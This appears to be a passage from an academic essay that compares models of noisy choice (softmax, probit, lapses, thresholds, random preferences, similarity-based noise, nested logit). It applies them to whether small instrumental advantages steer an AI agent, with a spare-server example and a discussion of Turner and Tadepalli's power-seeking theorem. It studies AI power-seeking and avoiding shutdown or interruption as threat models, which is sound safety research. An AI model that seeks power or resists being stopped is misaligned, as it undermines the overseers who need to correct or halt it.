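Their own remedy puts the noise in ω. On each occasion the agent draws a slightly different attitude to risk and then maximizes expected utility without error. A higher average ω then always means fewer risky choices. But in the spare server example, every attitude to risk favors a 0.905 chance of success over a 0.900 chance of the same success, so the agent always reserves the server, no matter how small the advantage. Noise in an agent's preferences weakens the effect of a small advantage on choice only if some of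 those preferences favor the other option.

### How noisy people are on a 0-to-1 scale

We can roughly compare published estimates of β for people by multiplying each one by the range of payoffs in its experiment. Bland and Turocy report estimates for two laboratory games. In the first, from a study by Selten and Chmura, each player's payoffs spanned 10 units. The second is a lopsided version of matching pennies that Ochs ran for 52 rounds, and McKelvey and Palfrey later rescaled its payoffs to a range of 1.114. The 253 people in Apesteguia and Ballester's data chose between lotteries with prizes of 50 to 4,500 Danish kroner, a range of about 40 units of utility at ω = 0.66. The last column applies each β to the spare server.

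| Choices | β as reported | β on a 0-to-1 scale | Probability of reserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and Chmura's game | 1.229 | 12.3 | 0.515 |
| Ochs's game, rounds 1–16 | 1.856 | 2.1 | 0.503 |
| Ochs's game, rounds 17–32 | 1.568 | 1.7 | 0.502 |
| Ochs's game, rounds 33–48 | 3.306 | 3.7 | 0.505 |
| Lotteries | 0.275 | about 11 | 0.514 |

As a rule of thumb for people in the laboratory, a β of 4 to 16 would give probabilities of 0.505 to 0.520. That β range looks somewhat high, since about 2 to 12 fits these estimates better and gives 0.502 to 0.515. With either range, a person as noisy as these participants would choose almost at random despite the server's advantage.

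Estimates of β can depend heavily on the estimation method. For the last four rounds of Ochs's game, Bland and Turocy obtained an infinite β with one standard method and a β of zero with another. The first method is based on choice frequencies at which both players respond consistently to each other, and the observed frequencies lay closest to the point where nobody makes mistakes. The second measures how well each player responded to the opponent's actual frequencies, and by that measure the players did worse than if both had tossed coins. The two methods agreed much better for the middle rounds.

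The benchmark may also understate how often a person would reserve the server. Wilcox notes that people rarely choose a lottery that is plainly worse than its alternative at every level of prize, and that ordinary logit models poorly predict how rarely they do. Nearly everyone shown chances of 0.900 and 0.905 side by side, at no cost, would presumably take the second. The benchmark is more relevant when the chooser has to work out the advantage from knowledge of servers and failure rates, or when the advantage comes with drawbacks.

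### Larger stakes

If β is fixed per dollar, scaling up all the payoffs should make people choose more accurately. When one option is better by a tenth of the payoff range, a person whose β is 10 on the 0-to-1 scale chooses it 73% of the time. If every payoff is made five times as large and utility is proportional to money, βΔ rises from 1 to 5 and the person should choose the better option 99% of the time.

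Games allow a similar test. In Ochs's game, at the β estimated for the first 16 rounds, quadrupling every payoff should cut one player's use of the worse move from 38% to 23%, after accounting for the other player's adjustment. The equilibrium without noise stays at 20%, so a change in behavior would have to come from the noise. In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested for such effects in asymmetric two-by-two games, each with a single equilibrium in which both players randomize. They found little support for the predicted effects of payoff size. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better.

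In *Incentive Magnitude Effects in Experimental Games: Bigger is not Necessarily Better*, Pulford, Colman and Loomes (2018) compared one-off choices in twelve larger games at conventional payments and at payments five times as large.

These experiments count against combining a fixed β with utility proportional to money, but the assumption about utility may be the wrong one. If ω is 0.66, as estimated for the lottery choices with the usual model, multiplying every prize by five multiplies utility differences by only 1.73. The predicted probability in the example then rises from 73% to 85%, a change that an experiment could more easily miss. At ω = 1, multiplying the prizes changes no utility difference at all. An experiment that uses only money prizes cannot easily distinguish noise that grows with the stakes from diminishing marginal utility of money.

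However, participants in Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' study chose the coin toss more often for pairs with halved prizes. Contextual utility, combined with the money formula above, implies that halving every prize leaves choice probabilities unchanged. The absolute size of the stakes therefore seems to matter somewhat, although letting a coin decide is not quite the same as choosing noisily.

Partial adaptation would fit this mixed evidence. Suppose the effective β is λ/Rᵃ, where a = 0 gives a fixed β and a = 1 gives contextual utility. With λ = 10 and a = ½, the shared catastrophe lowers the effective β from 10 to 1, and the probability of reserving falls to 0.50125. No experiment described here determines a. To get people to choose more carefully, Wilcox suggests narrowing the range of possible outcomes while preserving the margins near the best choice, because scaling up all the payoffs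 may achieve little.

For an artificial agent, what counts as a small utility difference may be a design decision. A program with a fixed β becomes more decisive as its rewards grow, unless it first rescales them to a standard range.

If noise does adapt, how long the adaptation lasts also matters. In the experiments with tones, the relevant range was usually everything a listener had heard during the session, whereas Wilcox recalculates it for each pair of lotteries. Under Wilcox's rule, the spare-server agent's probability returns to 0.5125 as soon as the risk to the archive is gone. If the range instead covers every outcome the agent has faced, a single encounter with that risk keeps the probability at 0.500125 for all the ordinary jobs that follow.

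## Other models of noisy choice

Contextual utility scales noise differently from the softmax rule, but in both models an option's probability rises smoothly with its margin. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality is only one plausible model of noisy choice. Some alternatives give a tiny advantage almost full weight and others give it none, so whether an argument about small instrumental margins succeeds can depend on the model used.

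### Errors at a fixed rate

The simplest rival assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility except when it lapses. With probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the options, and otherwise it takes the best one. With two options, half of the lapses land on the better option anyway, so for any positive margin

P(better) = 1 − ε/2.

At ε = 0.1, the agent reserves the spare server with probability 0.95, and it would do so just as often if the advantage were 0.000001 instead of 0.005. Nine choices would usually reveal its preference, compared with about 12,500 for a softmax agent with β = 10.

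Designers of learning programs call this rule epsilon-greedy choice and use the lapses to make a program try actions it would otherwise neglect. Pitis notes that adding an irrelevant option distorts an epsilon-greedy agent's relative preferences. With ε = 0.1, the agent reserves the server 19 times as often as it starts at once. If the hasty method is also available, the ratio rises to 28. If the agent can instead reserve two servers and finish with probability 0.907, it reserves one server exactly as often as it starts at once, because it now chooses either option only when it lapses. A small advantage therefore has nearly full weight if it makes an option the best, but no weight if it only separates two options that are both worse than the best.

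The error rate also stays the same when a lot is at stake. With ε = 0.1, the agent picks certain failure over certain success 5% of the time, while a softmax agent with β = 10 does so about once in 22,000 choices. Economists therefore often add lapses to another model instead of using them alone. If the agent would choose an option with probability P when paying attention, the overall probability that it chooses that option is (1 − ε)P + ε/2. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, points out that lapses never reverse a preference, since the overall probability exceeds one half exactly when P does.

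### Thresholds and tolerances

In 1956 Luce described an agent that ignores differences below a certain size. If each cup of coffee in a long row has one more grain of sugar than the cup before, someone who can't taste a single grain has no preference between neighboring cups but may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. In Luce's model, called a semiorder, the agent prefers a to b only if U(a) exceeds U(b) by more than a threshold δ. If the utilities differ by δ or less, it has no preference, and we can suppose that it tosses a coin.

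With δ = 0.01, the agent reserves the spare server with probability 0.5, as it would if the server were useless. Whether small advantages affect its choice depends on how the options are bundled. Suppose three precautions are available and each raises the probability of success by 0.005. The agent has no preference about adding any one of them, but it always takes all three when they are offered together, because they raise the probability from 0.900 to 0.915, an increase larger than the threshold.

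Such an agent's behavior also changes abruptly as it becomes more discerning. If δ falls from 0.006 to 0.004, the probability of reserving jumps from 0.5 to 1, while choice probabilities stay the same for margins above 0.006 or below 0.004.

Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough, has a similar effect on small margins but doesn't involve randomness. An agent that accepts the first plan with at least a 0.850 chance of success starts at once if it thinks of that first, and reserves if it thinks of reserving first. The server's advantage makes no difference unless the agent's standard lies between 0.900 and 0.905. An agent that accepts any plan within 0.01 of the best one also takes whichever it considers first.

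Psychologists often define a "just-noticeable difference" as the difference that people detect in a certain share of trials, such as 75%. This is a point on a smooth curve, not a threshold below which differences have no effect. A softmax agent with β = 10 chooses the better of two options 75% of the time when the margin is 0.11, but far smaller margins still shift the odds.

### How much of the noise is smaller than the advantage

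The probit model replaces the Gumbel disturbances behind the softmax rule with normally distributed ones. The probability of choosing the better option is Φ(Δ/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Near a tie, this probability is about 0.5 + 0.4Δ/σ. An agent with σ = 0.16 therefore reserves the spare server with probability 0.5125, as does a softmax agent with β = 10.

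The two models differ at large margins. When Δ is 0.5, the softmax agent makes a mistake 0.7% of the time and the probit agent 0.09%. When Δ is 1, the rates are one in 22,000 and about one in five billion. Researchers could therefore distinguish the models by rare mistakes at high stakes, but not by choices between nearly equal options.

Noise can also be bounded. Goeree and colleagues mention the case in which the difference between the disturbances is uniformly distributed around zero, so the choice probability is linear in Δ until it reaches 0 or 1. If this difference ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the agent again reserves with probability 0.5125, but it never makes a mistake when the margin exceeds 0.2.

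These models agree about the spare server for a simple reason. Let N be the difference between the two disturbances, and suppose it is as likely to favor one option as the other. When N is larger in size than Δ, it decides the choice, and the better option wins half the time. When N is smaller, the better option always wins. So, leaving exact ties aside,

P(better) = ½ + ½ × (the probability that N is smaller in size than Δ).

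For the softmax, probit and uniform agents above, the noise is smaller than 0.005 on about 2.5% of occasions, which raises the probability of choosing the better option from 0.5 to 0.5125. The same formula covers lapses and thresholds, though their noise distributions are more unusual. A lapsing agent has no noise with probability 1 − ε and overwhelming noise otherwise. A threshold agent has noise of exactly δ in one direction or the other, which always exceeds any advantage below δ. The weight of a tiny advantage therefore depends on how often the noise is smaller than that advantage, which can't be determined from an overall measure such as the standard deviation.

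### A new utility function for each choice

In a random-preference model, choices vary only because the agent's preferences vary. Wilcox compares the model to an urn full of utility functions. For each choice, the agent draws one function, maximizes the expected value of that function without error, and puts it back. The probability of choosing a over b is the share of functions in the urn that rank a above b.

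How strongly each function favors an option doesn't affect how often the agent chooses it. In Apesteguia and Ballester's version, the functions differ only in risk aversion, but the agent's goal can vary too, so that it wants the archive converted on one occasion and a film rendered on another. As long as reserving the server yields some gain under every goal in the urn, the agent reserves it every time, whether the gain is 0.005 or 0.000001.

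This supports the view that agents will take any means that serves nearly all goals less strongly than it appears to, because the model makes a choice certain only if no function in the urn favors the other option. First-order stochastic dominance is one common way to guarantee this. It holds when one option gives at least as high a chance as the other of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. A free spare server meets this condition, but a means with a price does not, even if the price is usually worth paying.

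Suppose reserving the server delays the job slightly, and the agent's dislike of the delay varies uniformly between 0 and 0.008 across occasions. The server is worth 0.005, so the agent reserves it only when that dislike is below 0.005, which is 62.5% of the time. If the server were worth half as much, the agent would reserve it 31% of the time. When the functions in the urn disagree about whether a means is worth its drawbacks, the size of its advantage again affects how often the agent chooses it.

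The random-preference model can also give a means too much weight. Suppose 97 of every 100 utility functions put reserving the server ahead by 0.005, and the other three put it behind by 0.5 because on those occasions the agent cares about the team that owns the server. The average margin is 0.97 × 0.005 − 0.03 × 0.5, or about −0.010. A softmax agent that acted on this average with β = 100 would reserve the server 27% of the time. The random-preference agent reserves it 97% of the time, because its choice probabilities depend on how many functions put reserving ahead, and not on the size of the margins.

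Like voting, this can produce cycles. In Wilcox's example, an urn holds three rankings in equal numbers: C over D over E, D over E over C, and E over C over D. The agent picks C over D two thirds of the time, and D over E just as often, but C over E only one third of the time.

Bostrom's "nearly all goals" also differs from the urn because it covers the goals that different agents might have, while the urn holds only the goals that one agent moves between. If a means serves 97% of possible goals, an agent whose own goals all lie in the remaining 3% never takes it. The 97% would be a choice probability only for an agent that drew its goals from the entire range.

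### Options that are easy to compare

In the models so far, the noise doesn't depend on which options the agent compares. In a well-known objection to this, the statistician L. J. Savage described a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately picks the one with the bell over the plain bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony.

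The softmax rule can't reproduce this pattern. If the bicycle and the pony are tied, the bell must improve the odds against the pony exactly as much as it improves the odds against the plain bicycle. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a class of models that can reproduce it, first proposed by the psychologist Halff in 1976. The probability of choosing i over j is

F[(U(i) − U(j)) / d(i, j)],

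where F is an increasing function with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), and d(i, j) measures how different the two options are. The bell adds little utility, but the two bicycles are so alike that the ratio is large. Probit becomes a model of this kind if the disturbances may be correlated. The distance is then the standard deviation of their difference, which is small when both options share most of the error.

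In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo tested whether similar shapes are easier to compare by asking prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon describe a case with three rectangles, two with equal areas and a third that was slightly larger. The inmates picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape, although the difference in area was the same. The log-odds are 1.73 and 0.71, so in a logistic model the change of shape had the same effect as making the noise about 2.4 times as large.

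The same effect appears in choices between lotteries. In an experiment that He and Natenzon also cite, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a safe and a risky lottery until each of 21 Caltech undergraduates was about equally likely to choose either. The students then chose an improved version of the safe lottery over the original 95% of the time, but over the risky lottery only 78% of the time. Under the softmax rule, both figures should have been about 95%. Female túngara frogs choosing between recorded mating calls violate the same softmax prediction. They chose call B over A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, so they should have chosen B over C in at least 84%, but they did so in only 69%.

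The distance d must satisfy the rule that going from i to k by way of j is never shorter than going directly. If d could take any values, the formula would explain little. He and Natenzon prove that a set of pairwise choice probabilities fits the formula exactly when it meets one condition. Under this condition, an agent that picks i over j with probability 0.6 and j over k with probability 0.8 must pick i over k with probability above 0.6, while the softmax rule requires a probability above 0.8.

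To apply this to the spare server we need a specific distance. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose one for lotteries. Line up each option's outcomes from worst to best and compare them percentile by percentile. Let G be the total amount by which the better option is ahead and L the total amount by which it is behind. The margin is G − L, the distance is G + L, and ease of comparison increases with the ratio

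(G − L) / (G + L).

If the better option has no drawback, L is zero and the ratio is 1, its highest possible value, no matter how small G is. If, for illustration, the log-odds of choosing the better option are three times this ratio, people choose an option without drawbacks 95% of the time, as they did with the improved safe lottery at Caltech. The table applies this rule to four choices.

| Choice | Margin | Ratio | Probability of reserving |
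|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve for free, or start at once | 0.0050 | 1.00 | 0.953 |
| Reserve at a cost of 0.0001, or start at once | 0.0049 | 0.96 | 0.947 |
| Reserve at a cost of 0.004, or start at once | 0.0010 | 0.11 | 0.583 |
| Reserve for free, or settle for a partial conversion worth 0.900 for certain | 0.0050 | 0.03 | 0.521 |

The first and last rows have the same margin, but reserving for free beats starting at once in every respect, while choosing between a gamble and a sure but incomplete result means weighing a large possible gain against a large possible loss. On this model, a small instrumental advantage determines behavior when securing it has almost no downside and the options are otherwise alike. Many harmless precautions, such as saving a backup copy, meet these conditions, but few of the more worrying cases do, because gaining resources or avoiding interruption in those cases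 usually means disobeying someone, taking a risk or delaying the main task.

The formula can't be right for arbitrarily small advantages in every setting. If two rectangles are equally wide and one is taller by too little for anyone to see, the taller one has no disadvantage in either dimension, so the ratio is still 1. The formula is more believable when the agent can read the two numbers, since 0.900001 is plainly more than 0.900000.

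### Predictions for a vanishing advantage

The next table lists the predictions for a choice between two options. In the row where the utility functions disagree, all gains and losses shrink by the same proportion.

| Model | Probability of the better option at Δ = 0.005 | As Δ shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Softmax, β = 10 | 0.5125 | Falls to 0.5 |
| Probit, σ = 0.16 | 0.5125 | Falls to 0.5 |
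| Lapses, ε = 0.1 | 0.95 | Stays at 0.95 |
| Threshold, δ = 0.01, with a coin toss for ties | 0.5 | Stays at 0.5 |
| Satisficing, both options good enough | 1 or 0, depending on which comes first | No change |
| Random preferences, every function in favor | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| Random preferences, 97% of functions in favor | 0.97 | Stays at 0.97 |
| Similarity-dependent noise, no drawback | 0.953 | Stays at 0.953 |
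| Similarity-dependent noise, gamble against a sure result | 0.521 | Falls to 0.5 |

### Choosing a plainly worse option

These models are easiest to tell apart when one option dominates the other by a modest amount. Suppose someone can choose between a 60% and a 50% chance of the same prize. With β = 11, roughly the value estimated from people's lottery choices when utility is scaled from 0 to 1, the softmax rule predicts that they will take the 50% chance one time in four. Random-preference models predict that they never will, and lapse models predict that they will at a low rate that doesn't depend on the gap between the two chances.

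In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) compared three models using an experiment in which participants answered each decision problem twice. One model had a constant error rate, one added noise to the difference in utility, as softmax and probit do, and one drew a new preference for each choice. The model with noise added to utility predicted more violations of dominance than occurred. The random-preference model could not explain the few that occurred, though adding a small lapse rate would account for them. The constant-error model did poorly in general, which fits the Zurich students' tendency to contradict themselves more often as expected utilities drew closer. None of the three models explained all the patterns in the data when combined with expected utility theory.

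Violations were rare in the Caltech data, where the students chose the plainly worse of two lotteries in only 4% to 5% of trials.

Wilcox defends models like softmax with a two-stage account. People first check whether one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, which takes only simple comparisons of more and less. If one is, they choose it unless they lapse. Otherwise, they weigh the options against each other, and the usual noise affects their choice. The probability of choosing a dominated option is then ε/2, and a model that already includes lapses needs no extra parameter. Wilcox argues that only a badly designed decision-maker would skip such an easy and reliable check.

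The two-stage account is psychologically plausible, but it predicts a jump in behavior that probably doesn't occur. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10, the agent reserves a free server with probability 0.95. If reserving costs 0.0001, one fiftieth of the benefit, it is no longer dominant and the probability drops to 0.511. Under similarity-dependent noise, the same change produces a more sensible drop, from 0.953 to 0.947. Wilcox concedes that evidence about similarity is harder to explain away within the softmax family than evidence about dominance.

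The shortcut also depends on people noticing the dominance. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, report that most people prefer the first of these gambles to the second:

| Gamble | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually chosen | $6 with probability 0.05 | $91 with probability 0.03 | $99 with probability 0.92 |
| Usually rejected | $6 with probability 0.02 | $8 with probability 0.03 | $99 with probability 0.95 |

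The rejected gamble dominates the chosen one. It gives a 98% chance of at least $8, rather than 95%, and a 95% chance of $99, rather than 92%, while both give a 95% chance of at least $91. Its expected value is $0.30 higher, which is 0.3% of the range of prizes and comparable to the spare server's advantage. None of the models in the table predicts that a majority will choose the worse gamble when everyone prefers more money. The mistake is a systematic evaluation error, perhaps because a middle prize of $91 looks so much better than one of $8. Wilcox notes that the evidence for such mistakes comes from choices that were hypothetical or very unlikely to count for money, so people might make fewer of them with real stakes. Still, the evidence suggests that presentation can matter more than an advantage of this size.

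### Evidence from choices with tradeoffs

Dominance experiments favor random preferences over softmax, but some other choices favor softmax. Wilcox examined 16 pairs of lotteries from an experiment by John Hey. The two lotteries in each pair had the same average prize, but one was riskier. If every utility function in a person's urn is either risk-averse throughout or risk-seeking throughout, the person should choose the safer lottery equally often in all 16 pairs. Instead, people generally chose it more often as the estimated difference in expected utility grew, as softmax and probit predict.

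A second test uses three options, one of which is a random mixture of the other two. The mixture's expected utility lies between theirs, so it can't be the best option under any utility function. But in a 1963 experiment by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, people chose the mixture about 30% of the time, far too often to be explained by lapses. Defenders of random preferences can reply that people don't maximize expected utility, and some rival theories allow such choices. But for an agent that does maximize expected utility, as in the spare server example, these results suggest that some of the noise is in the comparison of options rather than in the goals.

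In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) tested whether each option carries its own fixed amount of noise, whatever the alternative. They gave 138 students at the University of East Anglia a safer bet and a riskier one. The safer bet offered some students a 90% chance of £10 and others a 65% chance, while the riskier bet offered a 25% chance of £40. Students chose between each bet and two series of improving alternatives, one of sure payments from £4 to £10 and the other of 10% to 25% chances of winning £60. Every choice came up at least three times, and one randomly selected choice counted for real money.

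As the alternative improves, people gradually switch away from the bet, and more noise makes the switch more gradual. If each bet has its own fixed noise, the same bet should appear noisier in both series. Instead, the riskier bet appeared noisier against sure payments, and the safer bet against the £60 gambles. Butler and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with random preferences, or with a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy in which the noise depends on the pair, but not with Wilcox's contextual utility. This weakens the support that contextual utility gained from its success in predicting Hey and Orme's data.

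Similarity would also explain the reversal, since a 90% chance of £10 resembles a sure payment more than it resembles a long shot at £60. Shubatt and Yang tested their measure on three large sets of choices, one between goods with several features, one between lotteries, and one between payments at different dates. For goods with several features, people made errors and contradicted themselves more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons as in the easiest. Their model captured 70% of the predictable variation in the choices between goods and over 90% in the other two sets, where it also clearly outperformed the leading models.

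Of these models, similarity-dependent noise with a small lapse rate seems to describe people's choices best, at least when they can see the relevant features of each option. Softmax is still a reasonable approximation when the options differ in many ways and the agent has to weigh those differences against each other. It predicts poorly when two plans differ only by a small, visible improvement, because people then choose the improved plan far more often than softmax would predict from their general level of noise.

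## Small advantages among many options

Most real decisions involve more than two options, and under the softmax rule the number of options affects behavior as well as their expected utilities. Suppose one option is better by Δ than each of k rivals, and the rivals are equally good. Dividing every term of the softmax formula by a rival's exponential leaves

P(best) = exp(βΔ) / [exp(βΔ) + k].

The odds of choosing the best option over all k rivals together are exp(βΔ)/k, so the log-odds are βΔ − ln k. The advantage multiplies the odds by exp(βΔ), as it does in a choice between two options, but without it the odds are 1 to k instead of even.

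Suppose the agent must pick one of several machines for the archive job. One machine has a spare server and finishes with probability 0.905, while the others have no spare and finish with probability 0.900. The table gives the probability that the agent picks the machine with the spare.

| β | 1 rival | 20 rivals | 1,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.500 | 0.048 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.050 | 0.0011 |
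| 100 | 0.622 | 0.076 | 0.0016 |
| 1000 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.129 |

With 20 other machines and β = 100, the advantage raises the probability that the agent picks the machine with the spare from 0.048 to 0.076, an increase of 60%. That machine is the agent's most likely choice, but the agent still picks a machine without a spare more than nine times in ten.

The agent picks the best option half the time when the number of rivals, k, equals exp(βΔ). For an advantage of 0.005, k is 1.65 at β = 100, 148 at β = 1000 and about 22,000 at β = 2000. A modest reduction in noise can therefore make up for a very large number of rivals. To be chosen half the time against k rivals, the best option needs an advantage of (ln k)/β. At β = 100, this is 0.030 for 20 rivals and only 0.069 for 1,000.

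The number of options matters less under other kinds of noise than under the softmax rule. If each option's disturbance is normally distributed, the best option needs an advantage of about 1.9 standard deviations to win half the time against 20 rivals, and 3.2 against 1,000. With the Gumbel disturbances behind the softmax rule, the figures are 2.3 and 5.4, because large disturbances are more common. An agent whose only noise is a lapse rate of ε = 0.1 picks the machine with the spare 90.5% of the time even with 20 rivals.

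### Many ways to gain the advantage

The count can also favor the better option. If m options have the advantage and k do not, the log-odds of picking one of the m are

βΔ + ln(m/k).

Suppose 20 machines have a spare and one does not. At β = 100, the agent picks a machine with a spare 97.1% of the time. It would do so 95.2% of the time if the spares were useless, and 92.4% of the time if each spare lowered the chance of success by 0.005. The agent would usually avoid the spares only if each one lowered the chance of success by more than 0.030. An observer who saw the agent choose a machine with a spare 97 times in 100 could easily overestimate how much it valued the spares.

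The number of options can thus make an agent either more or less likely to pursue an instrumental advantage. There may be many ways to pursue a general aim such as gathering more resources, but only one way to comply with a request to stop. However, a specific and elaborate plan for gaining power competes with many ordinary ways of doing the job. The relevant comparison depends on whether the question is about the whole category of actions or one action within it.

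### Red buses and blue buses

It may be wrong to count 20 interchangeable machines as 20 options. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in 1960, and Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) use the version that became standard in *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*. A commuter takes a red bus or a train with probability 0.5 each. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in color. The sensible prediction is that the commuter still takes the train half the time and each bus a quarter of the time. The softmax rule instead gives each option a probability of one third, so adding the blue bus lowers the probability of taking the train.

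Similar cases arise wherever options overlap. *LESS is More* (2020) describes someone who can reach a goal by two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two more paths on the right, similar to the first, lowers the Boltzmann probability of going left from 0.5 to 0.25. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among 11 equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases together about 91% of the probability.

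Whether a duplicate should count depends on where the noise comes from. If the agent inspects every machine separately and misjudges each one a little, it has 20 chances to overrate one, so the number of machines does affect its choice. If the agent errs only about whether spare servers work at all, the same error applies to all 20. Its choice is then effectively between having a spare and not having one, and at β = 100 it picks a spare with probability 0.622 rather than 0.971. The effect of duplicates therefore depends on how many independent errors the agent makes, which can't be determined from a list of its options.

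Nor is there a natural way to draw up the list. Picking machine 7 could be one option, or sixty if the agent can start at any minute of the hour. Pitis notes that when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, the softmax rule needs an additional assumption about how much weight each range of actions gets before utility enters. A designer can make that assumption explicit with a reference policy, which is a starting set of probabilities π₀. The rule becomes

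P(i) proportional to π₀(i) × exp(βUᵢ).

This form is common in training language models on human feedback, where a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behavior. The log-odds between two actions are then βΔ plus the logarithm of their reference odds. Splitting an answer into ten paraphrases also splits its reference probability, so its total probability does not change. The starting behavior now has as much influence as the number of options had before. At β = 100, an action with a reference probability of 1/21 and an advantage of 0.005 over the alternatives again gets a probability of 0.076.

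### Grouping similar options

Nested models apply the softmax rule in two stages, first to choose a group of similar options, called a nest, and then to choose an option within it. In the version Pitis describes, the agent can have one inverse temperature for choosing between nests and a higher one for choosing within a nest. If η is the ratio of the first to the second, a nest of m equally good options counts as m^η options.

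| η | Probability of taking the train | Probability of picking one of 20 machines with a spare over one without, β = 100 between nests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary softmax) | 0.333 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.881 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.690 |
| 0 (exact duplicates) | 0.500 | 0.622 |

This solves the bus problem as long as someone knows which options belong together. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) points out that estimates change with the grouping a researcher chooses. The right grouping for vehicles or apartments may also depend on things an outsider can't observe, such as which streets a tenant regards as one neighborhood.

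Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose inferring the nests from choices. They treat two options as similar if their relative odds never change when other options are added or removed. The red and blue buses are similar because the train takes customers from both in proportion, but the red bus and the train are not, because adding the blue bus changes their relative odds. They prove that this method can recover the correct nests when the data are close enough to the true choice probabilities. But they also prove that if an option may belong to several nests, with no limits on the parameters, the model can fit any choice probabilities. A nested model therefore supports a prediction about small advantages only if there is independent evidence for its nests.

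### Swapping the utilities of outcomes

A well-known formal result on power-seeking also relies on counting, but of goals as well as options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent values these three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, in some order. Swapping these utilities among the outcomes gives six possible utility functions, which together form the orbit of each one.

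A perfect maximizer goes left in the two orders that give death a utility of 10 and goes right in the other four. The proof for larger cases generalizes this comparison. If the agent favors death under some utility function, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it favor survival, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. No two of these swaps produce the same function, so at least twice as many functions in the orbit favor survival as favor death.

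Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if such swaps redirect its choices in this way. They prove that if a set of outcomes B contains n copies of a set A, any rule that depends only on expected utilities favors B over A for at least n times as many utility functions in each orbit as it favors A over B. The softmax rule meets this condition at every temperature. If death is more likely than both fruits together, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry more likely than death and the apple together. Satisficers and agents that minimize expected utility also qualify. An agent that always runs into the ghost does not, because no change of utilities redirects it.

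The next table applies the softmax rule to the six orders. Each row covers two orders, since swapping the cherry and the apple doesn't affect the chance of survival.

| Utility of death | Utilities of the two fruits | Probability of survival, T = 1 | Probability of survival, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 0.007 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 0.993 | 0.674 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 0.99995 | 0.746 |

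At T = 1 the agent behaves much like a maximizer. At T = 20 it usually survives under every order, even when it values death most. In that case death is still the single most likely outcome, with a probability of 0.419, but the combined probability of the two fruits is higher, as it is at any temperature above about 10.4.

Because the utilities span 10 units, T = 1 corresponds to a β of 10 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is within the range estimated for people in the laboratory. T = 20 corresponds to a β of 0.5, which makes choices much noisier. So with only two ways to survive, an agent that prefers death is more likely to survive than to die only if its choices are very noisy. With more ways to survive, much less noise is enough. If 1,000 survival outcomes each had a utility of 5 and death had a utility of 10, an agent at T = 1 would survive 87% of the time.

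In that case, the agent values death more than anything it could get by living, so its survival is not instrumental. It survives because most of its mistakes leave it alive. An agent that ignored its utilities and picked an outcome at random would survive two thirds of the time however its utilities were ordered, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers that agent too. So the theorem does not show that the agents it covers have a positive margin for survival, or that they act on one.

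The survival probability averaged over the six orders is exactly two thirds at both temperatures. The average is the same for any rule that depends only on the utilities, because each outcome receives each utility equally often across the six orders. An observer who considers all six orders equally likely would therefore predict the same chance of survival after learning that the agent has become less noisy, although less noise makes the agent's behavior depend more on which goal it has.

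### How large a tendency, and for which goals

The theorem counts utility functions but does not measure how strongly each one favors survival. A function that leads the agent to survive with probability 0.51 counts as much as one that leads it to survive with probability 0.99.

It also leaves open which goals an agent is likely to have. Suppose a developer trains Pac-Man to run into the ghost, which results in a 90% chance that the agent values death most, with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other four orders. The chance of survival is then about 0.11 at T = 1 and 0.59 at T = 20. It is higher at T = 20 because the agent's goals barely affect its behavior there, so the developer's choice of goals has little effect either.

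The theorem also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the game recorded which of four ghosts had caught Pac-Man, and the agent cared about the difference, there would be four ways to die and only two ways to survive. In their larger example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli count the screens an agent could be looking at after 1,000 steps. Far more of these screens show places outside the first room than inside it, partly because points and collected items appear on the screen. That count is relevant to the agent's behavior only if the agent could plausibly care about such details.

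In the same game, an agent's ability matters because it determines what the agent can reach. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never learned to leave the first room, so changing its rewards could not send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later program that explores much more thoroughly, can learn to reach many parts of the level, so changing its rewards can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. If so, greater ability could make power-seeking more common without any reduction in noise, because the agent would find more of the options that power makes available. They also mention cases in which the theorem gives no cause for concern, such as an agent whose goals match human interests.

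### Exact maximizers with unknown goals

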